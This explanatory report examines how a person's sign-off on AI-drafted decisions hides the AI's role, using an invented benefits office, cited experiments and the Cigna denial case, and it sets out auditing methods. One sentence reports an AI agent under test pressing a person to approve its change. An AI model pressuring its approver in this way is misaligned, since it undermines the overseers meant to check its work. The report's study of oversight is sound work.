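# Human Approval of AI-Shaped Decisions: How It Hides Their Origin and What Records Would Show It

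## How a person's approval can hide an AI's part in a decision

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare decisions that a person then approves. In a welfare office, a bank or a hospital, a system may rank cases by priority, summarise the evidence, recommend an outcome and write out the reasons before a member of staff reads the result and signs. This arrangement, commonly called a "human in the loop", keeps someone responsible for the decision who may also catch mistakes. But the signature is often all that anyone can find later, so a decision that an AI did much to shape appears to have started with the person who signed.

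In this report, the approver is the person whose signature, click or vote turns an AI's output into a decision. Upstream influence is anything an AI does before approval that changes what the approver sees, considers or concludes. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system in its decisions, as distinct from the developer that built it. Laundering occurs when approval makes an AI-shaped decision appear to originate with the approver, whether or not anyone intends it.

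### An invented example: the benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office that handles 1,000 applications a month, an AI system reads each file (the form, payslips, bank statements and letters), writes a half-page summary, recommends grant or refusal, and drafts the letter to the applicant. An officer reads the summary and the draft and clicks "approve". The officer is free to open the full file, rewrite the letter or reverse the recommendation, and nobody has told them to agree with the AI.

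One applicant lost her job in March. Her file holds payslips for January and February and a letter from her employer ending the contract. The AI's summary gives the wage from the payslips but omits the letter. The AI recommends refusal, and its draft reads, "I have considered the evidence you sent. Your income is above the limit." The officer approves it.

Afterwards the file contains the application, the evidence, the refusal, the officer's name and a date. The reasons are written in the first person, as the officer's own. The file lacks the summary that the officer read, the AI's recommendation, the original draft and any changes to it. It also doesn't show which documents the officer opened or what the officer would have concluded without the AI. The officer never saw the employer's letter, but someone reading the file a year later would suppose that the officer had weighed the letter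 and misjudged it.

Suppose reading a file from beginning to end takes 40 minutes. Reading 1,000 files a month would then take about 667 hours, the full working time of four or five people. Reading the summary and the draft takes three minutes per file, or 50 hours a month. The office bought the system to save the difference, so it can't ask the officer to read every file in full without giving up the saving.

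### How the AI's part drops out

The AI's part disappears in three steps: the AI shapes the material, the officer adopts it, and the office records only the adoption.

Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that an AI system's authority often begins before any final decision, because the system helps define what the decision is about. Need becomes a predicted cost, and merit becomes a score. Ji mostly discusses major life choices, but the point largely applies to the benefits office too. By the time the officer looks at the screen, the question "Can this household manage?" has become "Is the income above the limit?"

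An officer can accept an AI's draft with one click, but to reject it, they must go back to the documents, work out the reasoning again and write a new letter. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares this with government under China's Ming dynasty. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 and kept all executive power for himself, which left him more paperwork than one man could read. Secretaries came to attach a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve the slip, in vermilion ink, or write something else, but there was so much work that the draft became the decision in practice. Niu adds that an official who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong takes the blame alone, while one who follows it can plead that the system is usually reliable. The history shows how such dependence can arise, but experiments are needed to measure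 how strong it is in a modern office.

The office then stores the approved letter under the officer's name, recording the AI's sentences as the officer's reasons.

Ministers have long signed letters that civil servants wrote, and few people feel deceived, which is a good reason not to treat every AI draft as a scandal. AI drafting differs in two ways. An investigator can ask a civil servant why a document was missing from the summary, but can recover an AI's contribution only to the extent that somebody stored it. And because one system drafts all 1,000 letters, a tendency to overlook employers' letters affects every applicant who sent one.

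If an auditor checks whether a person approved each file, all 1,000 files pass. They would pass however carefully the officer had reviewed them, because an officer who spent 40 minutes on the evidence and agreed with the AI leaves the same name and date as an officer who clicked after four seconds. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a proposal for checking research results that AI systems produce, explains that a pass certifies the object that the checker examined, and that no procedure can decide in general whether that object matches what the author claimed. Here the auditor examined an approval, but the office claims that an officer exercised judgement.

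For the same reason, a low number of publicly reported AI failures is weak evidence that few occurred. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that AI failures were less publicly visible where state capacity and digitalisation were greater. Niu interprets this to mean that capable administrations absorb their failures internally. They may also have fewer failures, and the count of public incidents can't distinguish between the two explanations.

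### Four explanations for the same file

The refusal letter could have come about in several ways that people tend to run together.

The officer may simply not have noticed that day that the AI had left out the employer's letter. One missed error is poor evidence of how an approver usually works, and a tired colleague could have left the letter out of a handwritten summary too. West Midlands Police in England also missed an error when an AI assistant invented a football match that went into the force's intelligence.

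Automation bias, by contrast, is a tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The European Union's AI Act mentions it by name and requires developers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that one decision will rarely be enough to prove it, since psychologists usually establish a bias from many observations and someone also has to know what the unbiased decision would have been. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a strict measure that counts only the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then deferred to a wrong output. The benefits office couldn't apply that measure because its officer never records a first judgement. A heavy workload wouldn't prove the bias either, since *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that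 some studies found more dependence on automation under time pressure and others found less.

An AI's arguments can also persuade an officer who thinks hard about a case, whether the AI's conclusion is true or false. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people learn whom to believe. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mainly on science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer. The first four conversations gave the model a track record, such as always right or always wrong, and the fifth tested whether the participant still followed it.

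When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the model with the bad record persuaded them 48% of the time and the model with the good record 38%, and the researchers conclude that the two were equally persuasive. In another experiment, people followed language models more often than human advisers (83% to 65%). These percentages won't carry over to a benefits office, because the questions were hard (students who tried them beforehand averaged 47%) and an officer knows the benefit rules better than most students know physics puzzles. The finding about feedback is still worrying because an officer seldom learns that a refusal was wrong unless the applicant appeals.

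Asking the AI to explain itself is not a reliable safeguard. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Danry and colleagues in which explanations designed to mislead could persuade people more than accurate ones did.

Finally, the office's managers may know that nobody can check 1,000 files in 50 hours, but keep the officer as an approver so that they can answer complaints with "a person decided". People can also use a machine to hide their own part in a decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that officials may pass political choices off as the output of an opaque system, and Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use "agency laundering" for the wrong of obscuring one's responsibility by bringing in a technology.

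The file is the same in all four cases, but it matters which one happened because the remedies have little in common. A missed error may call for a better summary, automation bias may call for a different workload or interface, persuasion may call for prompt feedback on how past decisions turned out, and deliberate use of approval as cover may call for new managers.

### Why laundering needs neither intent nor fault

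A person's approval can hide an AI's part in a decision without anyone meaning to hide it, although the word "laundering" suggests a criminal who knows where the money came from. In the benefits office, the developer may have built a careful product, the managers may sincerely want a human check, and the officer may be conscientious, yet the letter still goes out in the officer's voice and the summary disappears. Consistent with this, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that people typically come to rely too much on a system without intending to offload responsibility onto it.

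Agreeing with the AI is not in itself a fault either, since an officer should follow a correct recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews the distinction researchers draw between reliance and appropriate reliance. Suppose the AI is right in 950 of the 1,000 cases. An officer who approves everything makes 50 mistakes. An officer who reverses 100 recommendations at random to look independent will, on average, correct 5 mistakes and create 95 new ones, leaving 140. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that, under the AI Act, measures against automation bias may likewise lead people to discount good outputs. When an officer wrongly refuses an application as a result, the applicant is among those harmed.

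Whether a decision was right is a separate question from where it came from. A refusal can be correct even when its origin is hidden, and an applicant who wants to contest it still needs to know whether anyone read her evidence.

### Earlier accounts of the problem

Legal and ethics scholars wrote about this problem before language models were drafting official letters. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) asked whether the appearance of a human in the loop matters, separately from whether a human is actually in it. They named the four possible combinations of actual and apparent human involvement.

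| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| **No person appears to be involved** | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is a feature that designers keep from an older object after it has lost its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where the leftover feature is a living person. Their example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who must turn away a driver for showing a digital insurance card when the rules require paper. The driver sees a human face and starts to plead, but the clerk has no power to make an exception. They argue that this harms the driver, who loses a real chance to contest the decision, and the public, which can't properly debate whether it wants such decisions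 automated. They concede that real cases come in degrees. The benefits officer falls in between, with full authority to reverse the AI but little occasion to use it.

*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) defines "quasi-automation" as the inclusion of humans as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated system. In one of its cases, a border officer receives an algorithm's estimate, based on airline booking records and social media, that a passenger may be a criminal. The officer may in theory ignore the estimate, but Wagner thinks this very unlikely, because border guards have on average 12 seconds to assess a traveller, according to the EU's border agency, and police also use the searches to calibrate the system. He relies here partly on conversations with people who know the practice. The officer is still personally liable for a mistaken search, because formally a human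 ordered it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone".

Wagner offers seven criteria for spotting quasi-automation: how much time the person has, their qualifications, how much liability they bear, the support they receive, how far they must adapt to the system, their access to relevant information, and whether they have and regularly use the authority to change the outcome. The benefits office does badly on the first criterion. Regular use of authority is harder to interpret, since an officer who works with a very accurate system should rarely disagree with it.

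In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the word, by analogy with greenwashing, for talk of a human in the loop that makes a system look as good as possible without disclosing what the human does. Others have used it for advertising that makes robots seem harmless. The paper points out that the term "loop" comes from control engineering, where a machine sends readings to an operator and the operator sends instructions back, and that a system that decides on benefits has no such return path. It also argues that deployers have a motive to be vague, because some European data protection rights cover only decisions made solely by automated means, so a deployer gains by mentioning a human. It cites a review of more than a hundred studies, by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision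 tasks.

These accounts deal with the approver's power, working conditions and public description. An office could address all three by giving its officer 40 minutes a file, every document and an honest job title, and someone reading the stored letter still couldn't tell which sentences the AI wrote or which evidence it left out.

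## Mapping where the AI's influence enters before approval

To find out what an AI contributed to a signed decision, an investigator can map the steps that led to it, working both forward and backward.

To trace the decision backwards, the investigator starts from the text that took effect (in the benefits office, the refusal letter) and lists everything on the approver's screen at the moment of approval. For each item, they ask who or what produced it and from what material, until they reach documents from outside the office, such as payslips. To trace it forwards, they start from all the outside documents and ask what was dropped at each step. They would find the employer's letter missing at the summary step, but they would overlook it if they only worked backwards, because nothing on the officer's screen came from it.

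At each step, the investigator notes what went in, what came out, who could have changed it, and what stored trace another person could inspect later. If there is no trace, the investigator should write "nothing" on the map rather than guess.

If the AI also flags some files for close reading and sorts the officer's queue, the map for the woman who lost her job in March might look like this:

| Step | What happens to her application | What remains afterwards |
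|---|---|---|
| Which cases the AI raises | It flags 100 of the 1,000 files for close reading, but not hers | A mark on the 100 flagged files, nothing on hers |
| In what order | Her file comes up after 30 plain refusals | The time of each approval, but no reason for the order |
| Which facts reach the summary | The wage does, the employer's letter doesn't | The payslips and the letter, but not the summary |
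| Which options the screen offers | "Grant" and "refuse", but not "ask the applicant" | Nothing in the file; an old copy of the software might show the buttons |
| What the default is | Refusal takes one click, while a grant takes a new letter | Nothing in the file; perhaps a log of clicks |
| Who drafts the reasons | The AI writes "I have considered the evidence you sent" | The final letter, but not the draft or any edits |
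| Who writes the request for approval | The AI heads the file "Routine refusal, ready to approve" | Nothing once the officer has clicked |

The first row is the easiest to miss, because a file that the AI failed to flag looks like a file that never needed flagging. To check it, an investigator would need the AI's scores for all 1,000 files. People are also responsible for some of these rows, and the map should name them. For example, someone at the office or at the developer chose the two buttons and made refusal easier to click.

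### How often the approver can change the outcome

The map should also mark the points at which the approver's answer can change the result. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify processes by how many such points they have. They use a model from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, which follows fixed rules but can pause to query an outside source, in this case a person, and continue with the answer. They count a question as "real" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. A question whose answer isn't used doesn't count, and neither does an emergency stop.

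In trivial monitoring, the person answers no real questions and can only let the process run or halt it. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner that shows a driver one route to accept or reject. In an endpoint action, the person answers one real question at the end, and that answer becomes the result, as when the driver picks one of several routes. In an involved interaction, the person and the machine go back and forth, with no preset limit, over where to go, when to leave and how often to stop.

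Approval at the benefits office is formally an endpoint action, because the officer can grant or refuse and that decision takes effect. If the officer could only approve the letter or halt it, that would be trivial monitoring. But an officer who clicks "approve" 1,000 times is treating an endpoint action as trivial monitoring, even though the software hasn't changed. Chiodo and colleagues see a similar shift in a court case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. They also acknowledge that the types are hard to tell apart in practice, since a process can have a person answer many questions for show without using the answers.

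The types tend to go wrong in different ways. Someone who can only stop a process may get tired or lack the courage to stop it. An endpoint action depends entirely on one screen, so leaving information off the screen does the most damage there, as it did to the woman in the example. In an involved interaction, many small exchanges can look like serious engagement while changing very little.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, but they argue that it unavoidably makes responsibility harder to attribute. Each real question reveals something about what the machine is doing, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones with readable questions in between, and the result is easier to explain. But each answer also affects what the machine does next, so nobody can easily tell which contribution mattered most. With a single choice at the end, they say, the human part is clear,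 because someone decided to use the system and someone decided to accept its output.

Suppose the benefits office replaces its one click with three yes-or-no questions: is the applicant still employed, does she live with a partner, and does she have savings? The officer answers yes, no and no, and the AI drafts a refusal. The refusal is much easier to explain, because the answers show that the office thought she still had her job. Blame is also less clear, as Chiodo and colleagues predict, because the officer gave the wrong answer but the AI had put two payslips next to the question and left out the employer's letter.

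Although the one-click version makes it easy to say who approved the refusal, it isn't really clearer about blame, because it hides the AI's omission, which caused the mistake in both versions. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against making the approver a scapegoat, so they must want more from an attribution than a clear signature.

The trade-off also depends on the length of the exchange. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, and an investigator with the same version of the AI could run all eight. If changing "employed" to "not employed" turned the refusal into a grant, that answer was decisive. Twenty such questions have 1,048,576 sets of answers, and a free conversation has no finite list. The trade-off is therefore weak for a short, structured, logged exchange and much stronger for a long chat, where researchers have to rely on estimates like those in *I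 Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026). Such estimates require the log of the interaction, not just the finished text.

### What a summary does to its reader

The benefits office has a real counterpart in the UK Home Office, which uses a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) explains that staff spend a lot of time analysing these transcripts. According to a later ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, technical specialists checked every summary in the pilot before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and 23% of users were not fully confident in the rest.

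In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by a digital rights campaigner and a university co-author, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that a human signature on the decision doesn't address what the tool showed the caseworker. They report that applicants don't learn that the Home Office used AI in their case and can't see or correct the summary of their own interview, and that the Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister, Norris (2026), says that the tool is only an aid and that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding. Alsherif and Deen say that caseworkers don't have to check the AI's output against the original. Both statements can be true, since someone can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. Norris mentions regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, but not the specialist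 review of every summary that served as a safeguard in the pilot.

A rule to read everything is more useful if people read the evidence before the summary. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the effect of reading order on 278 people in the United States, using products from Amazon. For each of four products, participants read the description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product on five-point scales after each of these three steps. The researchers reversed the judgements in Amazon's real summaries to make positive and negative versions with the same structure.

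On average, the summary moved people's attitude to the product 0.64 points in its own direction, and their intention to buy 0.61 points. In a regression, the summary shifted attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when they contradicted the summary, people moved further towards the reviews. The underlying evidence can therefore correct a summary if someone reads it afterwards, but the benefits office bought its system so that officers wouldn't have to read the evidence.

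Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran a larger experiment and found smaller effects. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues, some without an AI summary and others with a summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with no summary, summaries that stressed benefits moved attitudes in their direction by 0.25 standard deviations, and those that stressed harms did so by 0.27. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. The effects on intentions and policy support were smaller, from 0.04 to 0.23. Putting the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle added only 0.10 to 0.17 to the effect on attitudes, and had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

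One plausible reason for the difference is that readers in Xu's experiment had the whole page in front of them, while Wang's participants saw one source at a time and had to give a rating before seeing the next. An officer who reads the summary first, and perhaps never opens the file, is closer to Wang's participants. Neither group had an officer's training or duty to the applicant, so the numbers are a reason to mark the summary as an important step on the map, but they can't be used to estimate its effect in an office.

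AI summaries can also leave out facts in a pattern that nobody could see in one file. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* used the care records of 617 older people in London, made a second version of each with the gender swapped, and had several models summarise both. The charity Patient Safety Learning (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model made women's health problems look less severe than men's and sometimes left out details of women's needs, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference. Both models date from 2024, so the study is more useful for its method than as evidence about current systems. Each summary might have seemed reasonable to the social worker who read it, and researchers could find the pattern only because someone had kept the records and could run them again.

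### The missing option, the draft and the request

The screen in the benefits office has no button for "ask the applicant", so an officer who doesn't know whether an applicant still has her job must guess or leave the system. AI advice may make people less likely to want such a button. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without AI declined to answer at rates of 36% and 44% in two studies. The option of asking an AI nearly eliminated this, even without unsolicited advice, and paying people for accuracy didn't significantly restore their willingness to hold back. A fall in requests for more information after an office installs an AI may be the only trace this influence leaves in its records.

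AI recommendations seem to have more influence when they come with reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that recommendations with a justification moved people's moral choices about as much as the view of a human majority did, while those without one had little effect. Participants who read the AI's reasoning were also more satisfied with their own answers. An AI that drafts an officer's reasons before the officer has formed any can therefore influence the decision itself.

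Drafting with an AI can affect the writer's own views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned that way.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up study that several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who saw biased suggestions as they typed ended up nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position the suggestions favoured than people who wrote unaided. This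 was true even of the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks beforehand and found a similar shift on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift.

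The result about people who accepted no AI text is the most awkward one for the map. Even if an office stored every draft and edit, a letter in which the officer wrote every word would appear free of AI influence. To show that the AI may have influenced it, the office would also have to store the suggestions the officer saw and rejected.

Even an AI that takes no side can affect which considerations seem important. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed text that the same models had helped to produce. The chatbots were instructed to help participants think without recommending anything. On a questionnaire immediately afterwards, those who had talked to an AI gave more weight to personal goals, such as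 achievement, relative to social ones. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations and had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI.

An investigator who interviewed the officer a week later would probably find nothing unusual about the officer's values. But the participants' written advice kept words and ideas from their own conversations with the AI, so a stored conversation could show influence that a later interview couldn't.

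The message asking for approval also belongs on the map, because it can pressure the approver. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that an AI agent under test pressed a person to approve its change, and that the person refused.

### Influence often improves the answer

The evidence on accuracy mostly suggests that an approver does better with the AI than without it, although the experiments so far might suggest avoiding it. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing examination, read an AI's analysis, and could then change their answers. Over 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

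Across the eight models in the study, people changed an average of 27.6% of their answers. They went from wrong to right in 17.3% of all cases and from right to wrong in 2.8%. Most of the other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Nobody in the sample abandoned a right answer after reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's output, but 6.6% of answers went from right to wrong with the worst of the small models. Better models have come out since, so the balance may be even more favourable today.

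People sometimes gave up a correct answer even when the AI's answer was also correct. They did so in 5.6% of these cases, compared with 10.3% when the AI was wrong. One participant switched after noticing a phrase in the analysis that seemed to fit another option. A log that kept only "AI recommended B" would miss part of this influence, so an office needs to keep the exact text that the approver read. Participants' own explanations are less reliable because they wrote them after learning the correct answers.

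Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether a flattering AI pushes people further in the direction they already lean, as many fear. They recruited 1,500 people and gave each person ten of 30 tasks, which included investment choices, sharing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, talked to an AI or didn't, and then decided. The ordinary AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet the conversation brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts the researchers asked beforehand, 82% had predicted the opposite.

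Where a task had a correct answer, the AI also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Making it more sycophantic weakened the depolarising effect but still didn't leave people further apart than having no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the AI's replies outweighed the flattery. An investigator who finds a lot of AI influence on a decision therefore shouldn't assume that it made the decision worse.

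### What "I decided this myself" is worth

When an investigator asks the benefits officer about the refusal, the officer may sincerely say, "I decided this myself." If the officer means that nobody ordered them to refuse, they are in a good position to know. They may also mean that they would have refused without the AI. That is a claim about something that never happened, and the experiments give reason to doubt it.

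In Wang's experiment, participants ranked the sources by how helpful they had been. In about 28% of cases they ranked the reviews above the AI summary although the summary had influenced them more, and the reverse was true in only about 5%. Helpfulness isn't quite the same as influence, so some of these people may have understood what influenced them. Dolan reports that most of the people who saw the biased writing suggestions denied that the assistant had affected their thinking. In the experiment on values, people's opinions of the AI didn't predict whose priorities had shifted. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the AI made people more confident that they had chosen well, so an officer's confidence doesn't show that they reached the decision alone.

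People do notice some influence, however. Wang's participants matched the ranking to the more influential source about two-thirds of the time. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested AI arguments tailored to the reader's personal details. People reported feeling more influenced and changed their judgements anyway, though their trust in the AI and their confidence did not rise significantly. An approver who says "the AI swayed me" is therefore probably worth believing, more so than one who says it didn't.

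The strength of the denial as evidence depends on how often people would make it if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI changed the outcome in 100 of 200 decisions. If officers say "I decided this myself" in 80 of those 100 decisions and in 95 of the other 100, then 80 of the 175 statements, or 46%, are mistaken, and an investigator who started at 50% has learned very little. If officers said it in only 20 of the 100 decisions that the AI changed, then 20 of the 115 statements, or 17%, would be mistaken, and the statement would be good evidence. Nobody has measured these rates for benefits officers, but the experiments with summaries and writing assistants suggest that the first case is more realistic.

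An investigator will usually learn more by asking about things the officer did or saw, such as whether they opened the employer's letter, read the summary before the payslips, or changed any of the draft. An officer can answer these questions from memory soon after the decision, and someone else can check the answers if the office logged which documents were open and when.

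## Testing whether the approver exercised judgement

An auditor can't tell from one approved refusal whether the officer thought about it, but can learn a good deal from a few hundred decisions. The office's systems may already record how long each approval took, how often officers rejected the AI's recommendation, and which documents they opened. The auditor can gather the rest of the evidence by questioning officers, asking colleagues to decide the same files again, and planting mistakes to see who catches them.

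### Time per case

Timing can prove that an approver didn't read a whole file, for example if the file takes 40 minutes to read and they approved it after three. A long review time proves much less, because the approver may have left the file open over lunch, or read every page and then deferred to the AI.

The best-known timing evidence concerns Cigna, a US health insurer. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica article, describes a system called PxDx. The software flags claims where the diagnosis is not one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment, and a company doctor signs the denials. PxDx is much simpler than a language model, but the doctor's signature has the same role as the benefits officer's click. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way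 in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month. Another told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. The single doctor's count gives a separate estimate that doesn't rely on the 1.2-second figure. A doctor who worked 160 hours that month and did nothing else would have had 9.6 seconds per claim. Nobody can read a patient's records in that time, though a doctor might be able to check whether a diagnosis code is on a list.

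The two sides disagree about which of those tasks the doctors had to do. Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says it wouldn't support the patients' case anyway. Cigna argues that doctors could rely on coverage policies that already reflected the medical evidence, and needed only the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information from the claim. The patients reply that Cigna had promised them a doctor's decision on medical necessity and gave them a rubber stamp. In its answer to their complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

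The patients sued in a federal court in California in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their main claim, for benefits under the federal law on employee benefit plans, but allowed two others, for breach of fiduciary duty and for violating California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News notes that a judge at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible. The judge also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had never evaluated their insurance claims. If Cigna is right, half of the plaintiffs were mistaken about how the company had decided their claims.

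By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides asked the court to give the patients until 29 October 2026 to file their request to sue on behalf of a wider class. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027, so it has yet to decide how long the doctors took or should have taken.

An auditor should also ask for the time spent on each case, because very different patterns of review can produce the same average. Doctors who spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred and no time on the other 99 would also average 1.2 seconds.

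### The override rate

Suppose again that the AI in the benefits office is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and that the officer rejects 20 of its recommendations, an override rate of 2%. Those 20 rejections could be any of the following:

| AI errors caught | Good recommendations rejected | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 19 | 68 |
| 0 | 20 | 70 |

If the officer catches *c* errors, the number of wrong decisions left is (50 − *c*) + (20 − *c*), or 70 − 2*c*. The officer improves on the AI only if more than half of the overrides are right. Overriding 20 files at random would give roughly the result in the third row.

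The override rate alone doesn't show whether an officer exercised judgement. Combined with the AI's error rate, it gives the maximum share of errors the officer could have caught. If the AI made 50 errors and the officer rejected 20 recommendations, the officer caught at most 40% of the errors. The auditor also needs to know what the office counts as an override, since some software may count a spelling correction in the letter.

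A high rate can be just as misleading. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game about repaying money, and participants earned more if they picked someone who had done well. Some participants chose alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this second group which AI had graded the applicants.

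Participants often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more than the discriminatory one. The generic AI still shifted choices in its own direction, since participants without AI had favoured women and those who saw its grades favoured men. An auditor who saw only the override rate might have missed this influence and praised the participants' independence. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion (rejecting a machine's advice too readily) rather than automation bias.

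In the experiment, following the generic AI was both profitable and discriminatory, so an auditor has to define a wrong decision before counting how many the approver caught.

Experts can reject good advice too. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, the AI identified every case of severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, while the cardiologists working alone had misdiagnosed 20.6% of them. Their reporting changed little after they saw the AI's output, particularly among the most experienced.

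### Access to evidence and the cost of refusing

To test access, the auditor can pick decisions that depended on a document missing from the AI's summary, like the employer's letter, and check how often the officer opened it. If no officer did, their formal right to see the whole file made no difference. A log of opened documents can still make an officer look careful for opening each one for a second, or careless for correctly granting a benefit without needing the letter.

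A job description can easily grant authority to refuse, so the auditor should look for people who used it and find out what happened to them. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who reviewed cases for Cigna while the company tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on them. Day says she kept finding mistakes in files prepared by nurses, such as the wrong body part or disease. In one file, a newborn needed tests for epilepsy, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected it and avoided a near-certain denial. She says her managers didn't want to hear about the mistakes, put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster. No AI prepared those files, but an approver who checks an AI's work can face the same pressure.

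A time target can put careful officers at a disadvantage even if no manager intends it to. If reversing a recommendation takes 40 minutes instead of the usual three, a benefits officer who reverses all 50 errors in a month needs about 81 hours rather than 50, even if spotting the errors takes no extra time. An auditor who sees a monthly target of 50 hours therefore knows that the officer can't meet it while correcting every error.

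Disagreeing with an AI can also have later consequences. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a finding that doctors who do so could be in greater danger of losing a malpractice suit. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, which officers don't get just from knowing that they may refuse.

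### Reasons without the AI, and a second decision

An auditor can take away the summary and the draft letter and ask the officer to explain the decision. The best test is to ask about a fact the AI left out, such as how the woman's job ended, because only an officer who had read the employer's letter is likely to know it. But an officer who gets through 20 files an hour may forget a case they judged well.

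In a blind re-decision, a second officer decides a sample of files from the original evidence, without seeing the AI's output or the first officer's decision. High agreement between the two officers does not by itself show that the first exercised judgement. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the second officer is always right, a first officer who approved everything unread would still agree with the second on about 95 files in 100.

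The auditor needs files where the second officer disagrees with the AI, because these show whether the approver's decision matched the officer's or the AI's. A sample of 100 would contain only about five such files. Collecting 50 would mean re-deciding all 1,000 files, which would take 667 hours.

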